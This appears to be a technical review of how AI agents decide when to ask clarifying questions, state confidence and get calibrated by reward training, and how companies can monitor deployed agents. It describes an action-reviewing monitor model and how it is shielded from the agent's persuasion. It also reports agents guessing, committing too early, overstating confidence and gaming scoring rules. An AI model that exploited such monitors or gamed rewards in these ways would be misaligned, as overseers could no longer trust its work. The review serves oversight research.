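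Agents asked product managers fewer questions than they asked architects, but made more errors with them. When agents had settled on which code to change, they chose the wrong place in 56% of turns with product managers and 23% with architects. The final pass rates were 30.5% and 78.5%, respectively. Deng and colleagues attribute the small number of questions to the product manager's clear, stable goals and inability to answer technical questions. The architect discusses the approach before any work begins and tests the result thoroughly, which both invites questions and improves the code.

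An agent may also ask fewer questions because its users give fuller instructions, which is a more welcome cause. In the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of incomplete software issues and 8% of complete ones under a neutral prompt. At those rates, it would ask on 32% of runs if half of its users' requests were incomplete, and on 26% if users learned to write better requests and only three in eight were incomplete. Users who gain experience with an agent could plausibly cause such a decline by themselves.

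An agent may also find the missing information without asking, for example by reading other files in the project. If the answer it finds is right, this lowers $e$ and does no harm. If it finds only a pattern that suggests an answer, it may guess wrongly and lower $s$ instead. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome, which would mean a low $f$ and a high $s$. Checking the runs in which an agent asked no question would test whether it manages this.

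### Changes to prompts and agent software

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the surrounding software affects whether agents ask questions. The team, at the data company Scale AI, gave tasks from HiL-Bench, which all contain hidden gaps, to complete products such as Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). With default settings, these agents hardly used their built-in tools for asking the user. In some products, the software strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code.

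The researchers then told the agents that they must ask questions, that they would fail otherwise, and that hints in the code were not good enough. Codex went from an average of 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7.3% to 53.3%. GPT-5.5 was evidently already able to ask useful questions before it received these instructions.

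Claude Code reacted much less. It asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt, and its success rate reached 12.0%. When it was unsure, it tended to infer the answer from the existing code. Instructions that ruled out this kind of inference raised its low success rate by about a fifth, so at least some of the answers it had inferred were wrong.

These gains overstate how much asking more would help in ordinary work, because every task had gaps and an agent that asked about everything would have lost little. On tasks without gaps, the same instructions might only have raised $f$.

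The software that runs a model can make it more or less likely to stop. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's software to OpenClaw, it correctly stopped on 92.2% of the tasks where it should have, up from 79.0%, but correctly carried out only 69.5% of the others, down from 76.1%. The model also ran on a different cloud service, which could explain part of the change. GPT-5.5's results hardly changed after the same move.

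Developers often change their prompts when they adopt a new model, so a drop in an agent's questions after an upgrade may be due to the prompts rather than the model. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, for example, advises developers to tell coding agents explicitly when to continue and when to ask for help. Running the old model with the new prompts, and the new model with the old ones, would separate the two effects.

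### Automatic approval

The most abrupt fall in how often an agent stops to ask can come from a product setting. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews these actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 14, 2026. Anthropic has since extended the change, and its documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code.

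Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a model reviews the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those within the project without review. For riskier actions, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

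In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, this process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so nearly all routine approval requests disappear. A chart that counts every stop would make it seem that the agent had suddenly become far more confident, even though the earlier stops came from a product rule rather than the agent's doubt.

Losing those stops may do little harm. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts, compared with 61% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers on real projects might be more careful. In the earlier test, auto mode also let through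 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Claude is therefore told to raise its threshold for asking at the same time as the approval requests disappear. Some requests may become more common, since an agent whose action is blocked may ask the user for permission directly. A comparison of Claude Code's request rate before and after August 2026 would have to count clarification and approval requests separately and compare sessions in the same mode.

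### The missing long-run study

No long-run study has yet separated these causes. Anthropic's study follows real use over several months but doesn't connect questions with errors. Liu and colleagues use the same tasks across model versions, but the tasks are artificial and the study counts refusals together with questions. Other comparisons between weaker and stronger agents, such as the two in CURA, change the prompts and the agent's design along with the model.

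Developers seldom include calibration scores in their reports. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), the GPT-4 report of 2023 was the last report on a major model to show calibration curves. So there is no published series that could show whether calibration has declined, even for single answers.

A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, a period in which the company released several models. Researchers could use such data to study why the rate of questions changed, but they would need to know which sessions failed, which mode and prompts were in use, and what the older models would have done with the newer tasks.

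## How training changes the doubt an agent expresses

Developers train agents largely by reward. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score ignores expressions of doubt, an agent can learn to stop expressing doubt without getting better at the tasks.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how this happens with single answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way, including SWE-bench, and a reply that asks for clarification earns no more than a wrong answer.

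They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating this in the instructions. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance is worth −0.2, so the model should abstain.

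This argument concerns abstentions, not stated confidence. Under all-or-nothing grading, stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so an agent could guess every time and still honestly report 20% confidence. Training gives it no reason to report that number honestly or to inflate it.

### When a question pays

The same reasoning extends to clarification requests. Suppose success is worth 1 point and a question costs $k$ points. If the agent's chance of success is $p_0$ when it goes ahead and $p_1$ when it asks first, asking pays only if

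$$p_1-p_0>k.$$

If nobody answers the agent's questions during training, $p_1$ can't exceed $p_0$, so the agent has no reason to ask, and it has a reason to avoid asking if questions also use up a limited number of steps.

The available experiments don't test this directly, because in all of them a simulated user or patient answers the agent's questions. They do test whether rewarding only success teaches an agent to ask well when answers are available. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave an agent vague software requests and had it find the functions that needed changing. Training on success alone raised its score from 38.6 to 56.8 out of 100, but the share of runs that put little burden on the user went from 43.7% to 42.5%. A run counted as low-burden if the user could answer every question from the full version of the request. Runs in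 which the agent submitted a wrong solution without asking anything did not count as low-burden.

The researchers then deducted 0.1 points for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would take the user extra work to answer. They also rewarded the agent for following the user's preferences about how to interact. The low-burden share rose to 75.6%, while the task score stayed about the same, at 56.3. Better questions spared the user effort but didn't improve the result, which may be why rewarding results hadn't produced them.

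Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *CLEAT*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on task outcomes alone, and its success rate on a travel-planning test rose from 26.7% to 42.3%. Its accuracy on IN3, a benchmark that tests whether a model asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones, rose only from 65.7% to 66.1%.

Training can also make an agent ask fewer useful questions. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, had a small medical model investigate simulated patients by requesting one finding at a time, with a penalty for each request, before choosing a treatment. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Rewarding only the final outcome often raised the average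 score, but the model tended to commit too early, sometimes after one question, and failed rare high-risk cases. In another experiment, they first taught the model by example to gather evidence carefully, then applied reinforcement learning. The model's average reward rose because it asked fewer questions, but its results on high-risk cases got worse.

For example, suppose success earns 1 point, and asking a question deducts 0.05 points but turns failure into success in 2% of cases. Asking every time lowers the average score by 0.03 points. An agent that can't tell which cases need the question therefore scores higher if it never asks, even though it fails in those cases.

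However, asking so few questions didn't always maximise the reward. Murphy and Saenz calculated the best strategy under their scoring, and in one high-risk case it called for four findings where the trained model had gathered one. They attribute this to the single final score, which doesn't show which questions mattered. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved the results in all three training runs, though too large a reward led to excessive questions in a dose-adjustment task. The evidence on dangerous cases is thin, since the test set for acute diagnosis contained only two high-risk patients.

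*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a harsher way to discourage early answers. The simulator calculates which answers are still consistent with the evidence. In one example, an agent that answers too soon receives −7.42 points, whereas an unnecessary extra step reduces its reward only by a small time discount. This method works only where a program can calculate exactly what the evidence supports, which it can't do for most requests from real users.

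These results support a weaker claim than the scoring argument suggests. Rewarding success often fails to teach an agent when to ask, and it can lead the agent to ask fewer useful questions when asking is penalized. But none of these studies trained the same agent with and without someone to answer and then compared the questions it asked.

### Preference training

The earlier concern was about preference training, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report compared the model's calibration before and after this training, in curves that Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model assigned to the options closely matched its accuracy before the training but matched it less well afterward.

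The original model's calibration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining penalises the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. Preference training replaces this rule with human approval, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

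The GPT-4 result is dated and narrow. It concerned the probabilities one model assigned to the letters A to D, not the confidence it stated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarizes later studies. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that models with preference training stated confidences that were better calibrated than their word probabilities, so the training had not erased the models' information about how likely they were to be right. In 2025, Leng and colleagues found that such models still tended to be overconfident, and proposed including stated confidence when training the model that predicts people's preferences.

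More recent work studies reinforcement learning for reasoning, which usually rewards correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that this training often made models worse at abstaining. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models could become more overconfident as they reasoned for longer, but that reviewing their own reasoning could improve their calibration. Training does not always shift a model's expressed doubt in the same direction, so developers have to measure the effect for each model.

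### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues added stated confidence to the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns 1 point for a correct answer minus the squared error of $q$. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $Y-(q-Y)^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the squared error averages $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, as in the Brier score, so the expected reward is

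$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model can't change $p^2$ by stating a different number, so its best choice is $q=p$. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Some proper scoring rules would reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, a model that has probability $p$ of being right and reports $p$ as its confidence would earn $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is about −0.19 when $p$ is 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, which is more than the honest attempt earns whenever $p$ is below about 65%.

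Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
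| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the ordinary reward was 63% accurate, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. It would have had exactly the same ECE and AUROC if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Training still lowered its ECE there, from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary training harms calibration, and it did on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

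The combined reward improved discrimination as well as calibration, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt. On mathematics problems, the combined reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate model estimating confidence did equally well on ECE and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

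Xuan and colleagues trained a search agent with the same reward, and its accuracy halved. This may be because $p^2$ is nearly flat when $p$ is small. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the ordinary reward but only 0.03 to the combined one. On hard questions, a model may therefore gain more at first by stating 0% confidence than by improving its answer.

### Predicting a run's failure

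Confidence in a single answer is easier to train than confidence in a run whose outcome is dozens of steps away. In Hathidara's live training, the agent made six attempts at each task, and the outcome of each attempt became the label for the confidence the agent had stated at every step. The main part of the reward for each step was $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is the outcome of the attempt. GRPO already needs several attempts per task, so labeling requires no extra attempts.

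Hathidara's earlier training on recorded runs also covered WebShop, a simulated online shop. The AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from 0.46 to 0.85, but the WebShop recordings contained only about 20 successes. The form of the calibration reward made little difference on WebShop. Six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for a version that rewarded only the task.

In live runs on ALFWorld, four versions of the reward reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of that improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed runs are long, so only 5 to 6% of steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8 and 16%. Its Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054 are what an agent would get by always stating the base rate.

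Part of the remaining overconfidence may come from the reward itself. To keep confidence away from 0% and 100%, one version added $0.4\,c(1-c)$ to the reward for each step. If the true chance of success is $p$, the best number to state is then no longer $p$ but

$$c=\frac{p+0.2}{1.4}.$$

At a chance of 5.7%, this gives 18%. The agent trained with this version stated 16% on average, so its overconfidence roughly matched what its reward encouraged.

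The agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail. Its AUROC on the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. In the tenth of those steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

For attempts at the same task, however, the early AUROC was 0.61 without training and 0.59 to 0.66 with it, and no version met the standard Hathidara set in advance. The paired comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, too few to rule out a modest gain. The training method could plausibly explain the difference. If all six attempts at a task fail, every step has the same label. Training then lowers the agent's confidence on that task from the start, but there is no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

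Live training on TextWorld looked more promising at first. The AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole run. The trained agent's AUROC over those three steps was still only about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Hathidara also couldn't tell whether the calibration reward had an effect beyond teaching the agent to report a number consistently. The live WebShop experiment was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in only 0.9% of runs before training and 1.6% after it, and only two or three tasks had both successes and failures.

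### Rewarding useful questions

Rewarding an agent for each question to make it ask more also encourages needless questions. If a question earns 0.1 points and a completed task earns 1, ten pointless questions earn as much as completing the task. One safeguard is to penalize irrelevant questions, as Elfeki and colleagues did when they trained a model on HiL-Bench.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewarded proportions instead of counts. They trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes questions about an incomplete software issue before a separate agent starts work. The reward is the average of four scores:

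- the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer
- the share that are neither repetitive nor generic
- the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the full issue contains the answer
- the average importance of the information requested

The researchers set the importance weights by removing different kinds of information from issues and measuring which losses best predicted failure. Error messages ranked highest. A set of questions that fails one test gets no credit for later tests, so the model can't compensate for redundant questions by making them easy to answer.

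With CLARITI's questions, the coding agent solved 36.8% of 250 incomplete issues, compared with 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the full issue. With GPT-5's questions it solved 35.6%, or three fewer issues, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per issue and CLARITI asked 3.0. About 26% of CLARITI's questions concerned error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Asking more questions did not reliably help in the researchers' other tests either. As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them.

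When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the answerability score from the reward, success dropped to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its instructions. That conclusion may be too strong, since the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. The reward also scores one excellent question as highly as five, so it doesn't penalise a model for leaving other important questions unasked. And because every issue in the test was incomplete, the results don't show whether CLARITI refrains from asking questions when the instructions are complete.

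Another approach is to reward a question for what the answer reveals. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much an exchange raised the probability that the model assigned to the user's true goal. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the answer and $G$ a written description of the goal, $L$ tokens long, the reward is

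$$R=\frac1L\Bigl[\log P(G\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G\mid x)\Bigr].$$

Asking nothing, or asking a question whose answer reveals nothing, leaves the probability unchanged and earns 0. A model could still score well with a vague question if the simulated user volunteered everything in reply, so during training the researchers used a strict simulated user that revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions.

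They tested this on customer-service tasks from τ-Bench, with a small model writing the questions for a separate agent. Training cut the small model's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised average success from 14.9% to 17.8%, compared with 15.4% without questions. Across five agents, success was 3.7% higher than without questions. Rewarding question quality as judged by another model, instead of information gain, worked just as well on the retail tasks used for training, but success on unfamiliar airline tasks was 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the information-gain reward.

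The test sets contained only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. When Deng and colleagues removed the second term of the reward, $\log P(G\mid x)$, average success fell to 12.8%. But that term is the same for every question the model tries at a given point, so it cancels when training compares each question's reward with the group's average. Unless the two versions differed in how they treated asking no question, they should have learned the same thing, and the drop may be due to chance.

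Information about the user can also be useless for the task. Huang and colleagues give the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help to choose a flight, whereas asking when they need to arrive does. CLEAT therefore rewards questions by their effect on the outcome. During training, it starts from one point in a conversation and runs the task several times, with and without a given question. The value of question $z$ at point $h$ is

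$$g(h,z)=\mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid h,\ \text{ask }z]-\mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid h,\ \text{go ahead}].$$

This value is $p_1-p_0$ from the rule above, minus any penalty the benchmark sets for asking. A small controller learns to predict it, and CLEAT asks the user a question only if the prediction is above zero. A needless question gets no credit even if the run succeeds, because the run would have succeeded anyway. But if the benchmark doesn't penalize taking up the user's time, CLEAT will ask even when the expected gain is tiny.

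The value of asking a question also changes during training. It falls as the agent learns to manage without the answer and rises as the agent gets better at using answers. Huang and colleagues therefore kept updating the controller during training. Freezing it after the start lowered average scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score on each of the ten tests. It reached 63.7% on travel planning, 13 points above the best alternative, but on some other tests its lead was smaller than the variation between repetitions. On IN3 its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 66.7% for the paper's version of the information-gain reward. The IN3 result is the most relevant to calibration because a model can't do well on that test just by asking more or less often.

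CLEAT chooses from a fixed set of candidate questions, so it can't ask about a gap the set doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues tested it only with simulated users. Its training repeatedly restarts the same conversation with the same hidden goal, which would be hard to do with real people.

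## Using these signals to monitor deployed agents

A company that uses an agent every day seldom knows which runs failed, and it can't repeat every task with questions disabled. It can still monitor the agent's expressions of doubt with a routine of five steps:

1. Log questions, approval requests and stated confidence separately.
2. Group the runs by difficulty.
3. Give the agent a fixed set of complete and underspecified tasks whenever the model or its software changes.
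4. Audit a random sample of the runs in which the agent asked nothing.
5. Recalibrate the stated confidence when results drift away from it.

Published proposals recommend separate logs and random audits. The other steps are inferences from how base rates, task difficulty and software changes distort the scores.

### Logs and groups

Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), published by the company Brightbeam AI, sets out a detailed format for such logs. It defines a shared record for work that people and agents do together. Approvals, escalations, abstentions and questions asked during the work are separate kinds of event, so an agent that declines to decide doesn't look like one that has timed out. The record can also include the agent's stated confidence for each piece of work. CHAP is an early draft (version 0.2), and its designers say it still needs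 pilots and comparative studies.

In CHAP, a question the agent asks during its work comes with a deadline and a default answer that applies if nobody replies. Questions that lapse this way are worth logging, because the agent continues without a reply and the result is some evidence of whether it needed one. This evidence is imperfect, since users may be more likely to ignore questions about unimportant tasks.

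Each entry should also include the model version, the prompt and the permission mode. Without them, a product change that removes approval prompts, such as Claude Code's auto mode, could look like a change in the agent's uncertainty.

Grouping runs by difficulty helps analysts avoid mistaking a change in the mix of tasks for a change in the agent. Suppose an agent fails 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from half of the work to four fifths, the overall failure rate falls from 30% to 18% even though the agent hasn't changed. An analyst can correct for this by applying each period's failure rates for easy and hard tasks to the same mix of tasks. The groups should depend only on information available before the run, such as the type of task or how often an earlier version failed on similar ones. Run length is a poor measure of difficulty because runs that go badly often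 become longer.

### The same tasks at every change

Testing each version of an agent on the same tasks keeps changes in the work from affecting the comparison. Some tasks should include everything the agent needs, and others should leave something out. The rate of questions on the incomplete tasks shows roughly how often the agent asks when it should, while the rate on the complete tasks shows how often it asks needlessly. Rerunning the incomplete tasks with questions disabled shows which gaps cause failures.

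In the technical review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends comparing two versions task by task. This gives a more precise result than comparing their overall scores, because both versions are tested on the same easy and hard tasks.

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful if developers tune the agent on it or if users start giving the agent different work. Jarmak similarly says that any benchmark has to match the intended work and that the model must not have seen the solutions. A company could therefore hide part of the set from the people who write the prompts. When it replaces old tasks, it should run both the old and new versions of the agent on the replacements.

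### How many runs to audit

A fixed set can't reveal errors that occur only in real work, so someone also has to check finished runs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies check randomly selected outputs of their systems for defects and record how serious each defect was, when someone found it and how much human review the work had undergone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also recommends making some of its proposed audits random, so that trends are meaningful, and reporting these separately from audits prompted by a warning sign. Neither paper singles out runs in which the agent asked nothing, though there is reason to, because no user's reply affected their results.

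The number of audits depends on how small a change the company wants to detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the error rates in two periods. At 5% significance, the comparison raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. At 80% power, it detects a real change of the given size four times in five. The number of audits needed in each period is then about

$$n\approx7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

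where 7.85 is $(1.960+0.842)^2$, the square of the sum of the normal-curve values for those two choices. For the three updates that each cut the request rate from 32% to 26%, the formula gives:

| Update | Error rate among runs without a question | Audits per period |
|---|---|---|
| More capable agent | 29.4% to 13.5% | about 100 |
| Agent that misses more of its errors | 29.4% to 35.1% | about 1,050 |
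| Agent that asks fewer needless questions | 29.4% to 27.0% | about 5,500 |

Detecting the deterioration takes ten times as many audits as detecting the improvement, mainly because the deterioration is about a third as large and the number of audits needed grows with the inverse square of the change.

Suppose a small team runs its agent 200 times a month, and the agent asks no questions in about 140 of those runs. The team could confirm the improvement by auditing 100 runs from the month before the update and 100 from the month after. To detect the deterioration, it would have to audit every run without a question for about seven and a half months before the update and another seven and a half months after it, and by then the developer would probably have released another model.

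If the team audited only 100 runs in each period, it would detect the deterioration about 14% of the time. A result of "no significant change" would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had not become worse. With that many audits, the team could reliably detect only a rise to about 48% or more.

Such a team can learn more from the fixed tasks. By the same formula, it takes about 170 incomplete tasks per version to detect a fall in the request rate on them from 50% to 35%. Comparing results item by item can reduce the numbers further. If $\delta$ is the change in the error rate and $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two versions have different outcomes, the number of shared tasks needed is about

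$$n\approx7.85\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If unflagged errors rise from 20% to 26% of runs between two versions of an agent, the team would need about 770 runs of each version to detect the increase using separate samples of tasks. If it runs both versions on the same tasks and their outcomes differ on only 15% of them, it needs about 320 tasks.

Finding a single failure takes far fewer audits than detecting a change in the failure rate. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of cases fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since $1-0.75^{17}\approx0.99$. Seventeen audits are too few to show whether failures are becoming more common.

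### Rare failures and repeated tests

When failures are rare, a purely random sample contains too few to study. Jarmak gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would cut the measured detection rate in half. Auditors can sample more heavily from the runs they suspect, but then they have to reweight the results.

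For example, suppose that in 1,000 runs where the agent asks no question, it states low confidence on 200 and high confidence on 800. The auditors check 100 runs from each group and find 60 failures in the first and 20 in the second. Although 40% of the sampled runs failed, the estimated error rate across all 1,000 runs is $0.2\times60\%+0.8\times20\%$, or 28%.

Lin and colleagues point out that a test designed for a single use raises too many false alarms when analysts repeat it. If a company tested for a change every month, using independent tests at 5% significance, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed.

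Their remedy is a running score that remains valid however often the team checks it. Suppose the team knows the baseline error rate is 29.4% and wants to detect a rise to 35.1%. The score starts at 1. Each audit that finds a failure multiplies it by $0.351/0.294$, or about 1.19, and each audit that finds a success multiplies it by $0.649/0.706$, or about 0.92. While the error rate stays at 29.4%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

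If the error rate has risen to 35.1%, the score takes about 400 audits on average to reach 20. If it has jumped to 60%, the score takes about 40, so even a small team would soon notice a serious failure. But the calculation treats the baseline as known, and a shift to harder tasks could also set off the alarm. Using such scores within a run is harder because the agent's own actions produce the evidence, and Lin and colleagues consider this an open problem.

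### When to recalibrate

Audits also provide the known outcomes that Platt scaling requires. An analyst can compare the average corrected confidence with the success rate in the audited runs. With 100 runs, the success rate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so a smaller gap does not justify fitting a new curve. If the gap is larger, re-estimating the constant $b$ may be enough. Re-estimating the slope $a$ as well takes more data.

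The analyst should also track AUROC, since a new curve can keep ECE low even if discrimination has worsened. If the company also uses stated confidence on runs with questions, it needs to audit some of those runs.

### When to act on a signal

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, which Chow analysed in 1970. If a wrong result has a loss of 1 and handing over the task has a loss of $\lambda$, which is less than one half, the system should proceed when its chance of being right is at least $1-\lambda$. In Lin and colleagues' version for agents, the agent continues as long as its estimated chance of success stays above this threshold. The earlier example of a one-hour review and a four-hour failure gives $\lambda=0.25$ and a threshold of 75%.

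Shahid and colleagues give a sample policy for deciding which work people should review. People fully review work with a stated confidence below 70%, spot-check work between 70% and 85%, and skip or sample the rest. Critical tasks get a full review at any confidence. The thresholds are only illustrative, and they would not work for an overconfident agent. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher, so this policy would have sent about 38% of them to full review unless the tasks were critical.

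Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every handover, although some tasks are beyond the person who receives them. A method called learning to defer accounts for that person's error rate. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of two tasks. Its human colleague would succeed 90% of the time on the first, which involves familiar code, and 50% of the time on the second, which is in a language the colleague barely knows. With a 75% threshold, the agent would hand over both tasks. With learning to defer, it would hand over only the first, because the colleague is less likely than the agent to succeed on the second.

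Neither rule considers what happens if the agent simply carries on. Lin and colleagues therefore favour a measure that they credit to Zhang and colleagues, the intervention advantage. If $h_t$ is the run so far, $i$ is an intervention such as asking the user, and $U$ is the value of the outcome, the advantage is

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{do}(i),h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{continue},h_t].$$

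An intervention is worthwhile if this gain outweighs its downsides. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of making either mistake, and a two-minute check by the user would prevent it. Opening the wrong file wastes one minute, while dealing with the misdirected email takes five hours. On average, checking before the agent opens the file loses 1.8 minutes ($0.2\times1-2$), while checking before it sends the email saves 58 minutes ($0.2\times300-2$).

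An alarm that tracks only the risk of failure would be most urgent when it was too late to help. Once an agent has sent an email to the wrong person, for example, the chance of failure is 100%, but stopping the agent gains almost nothing.

The intervention advantage is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same run both with and without intervention. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to estimate it. Where mistakes are reversible, a company could intervene in a random half of the runs that trigger an alarm such as CURA's and compare the results with the other half.

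### How questions affect users

A clarifying question from an assistant can make a user less careful about the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, an experiment from November 2026, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made its recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation directly. Each person saw one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For instance, the assistant might recommend a lock that the user could install personally, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

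| | No questions | After questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an erroneous answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Kept the erroneous paragraph | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Reported the error | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |

The first row is the clearest evidence of harm. The differences in the two middle rows are in the same direction, but chance could explain them. People who had answered questions also spent less time reviewing the recommendation, 55 seconds on average compared with 81.

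Questions made users more willing to accept correct and wrong answers by similar amounts. Treating acceptance as a yes-or-no signal that an answer is correct gives an AUROC of 0.61 without questions and 0.62 with them. These figures suggest that users lowered their threshold for accepting an answer but were about as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When the assistant had asked questions, users accepted 60% of the answers with an error on a topic it had asked about, compared with 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that users may regard a topic as settled once they have discussed it. But the assistant had also tailored those parts of the answer to the user's preferences, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The users had nothing personal at stake, and the assistant gave advice but took no actions, so the effect may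 differ for agents.

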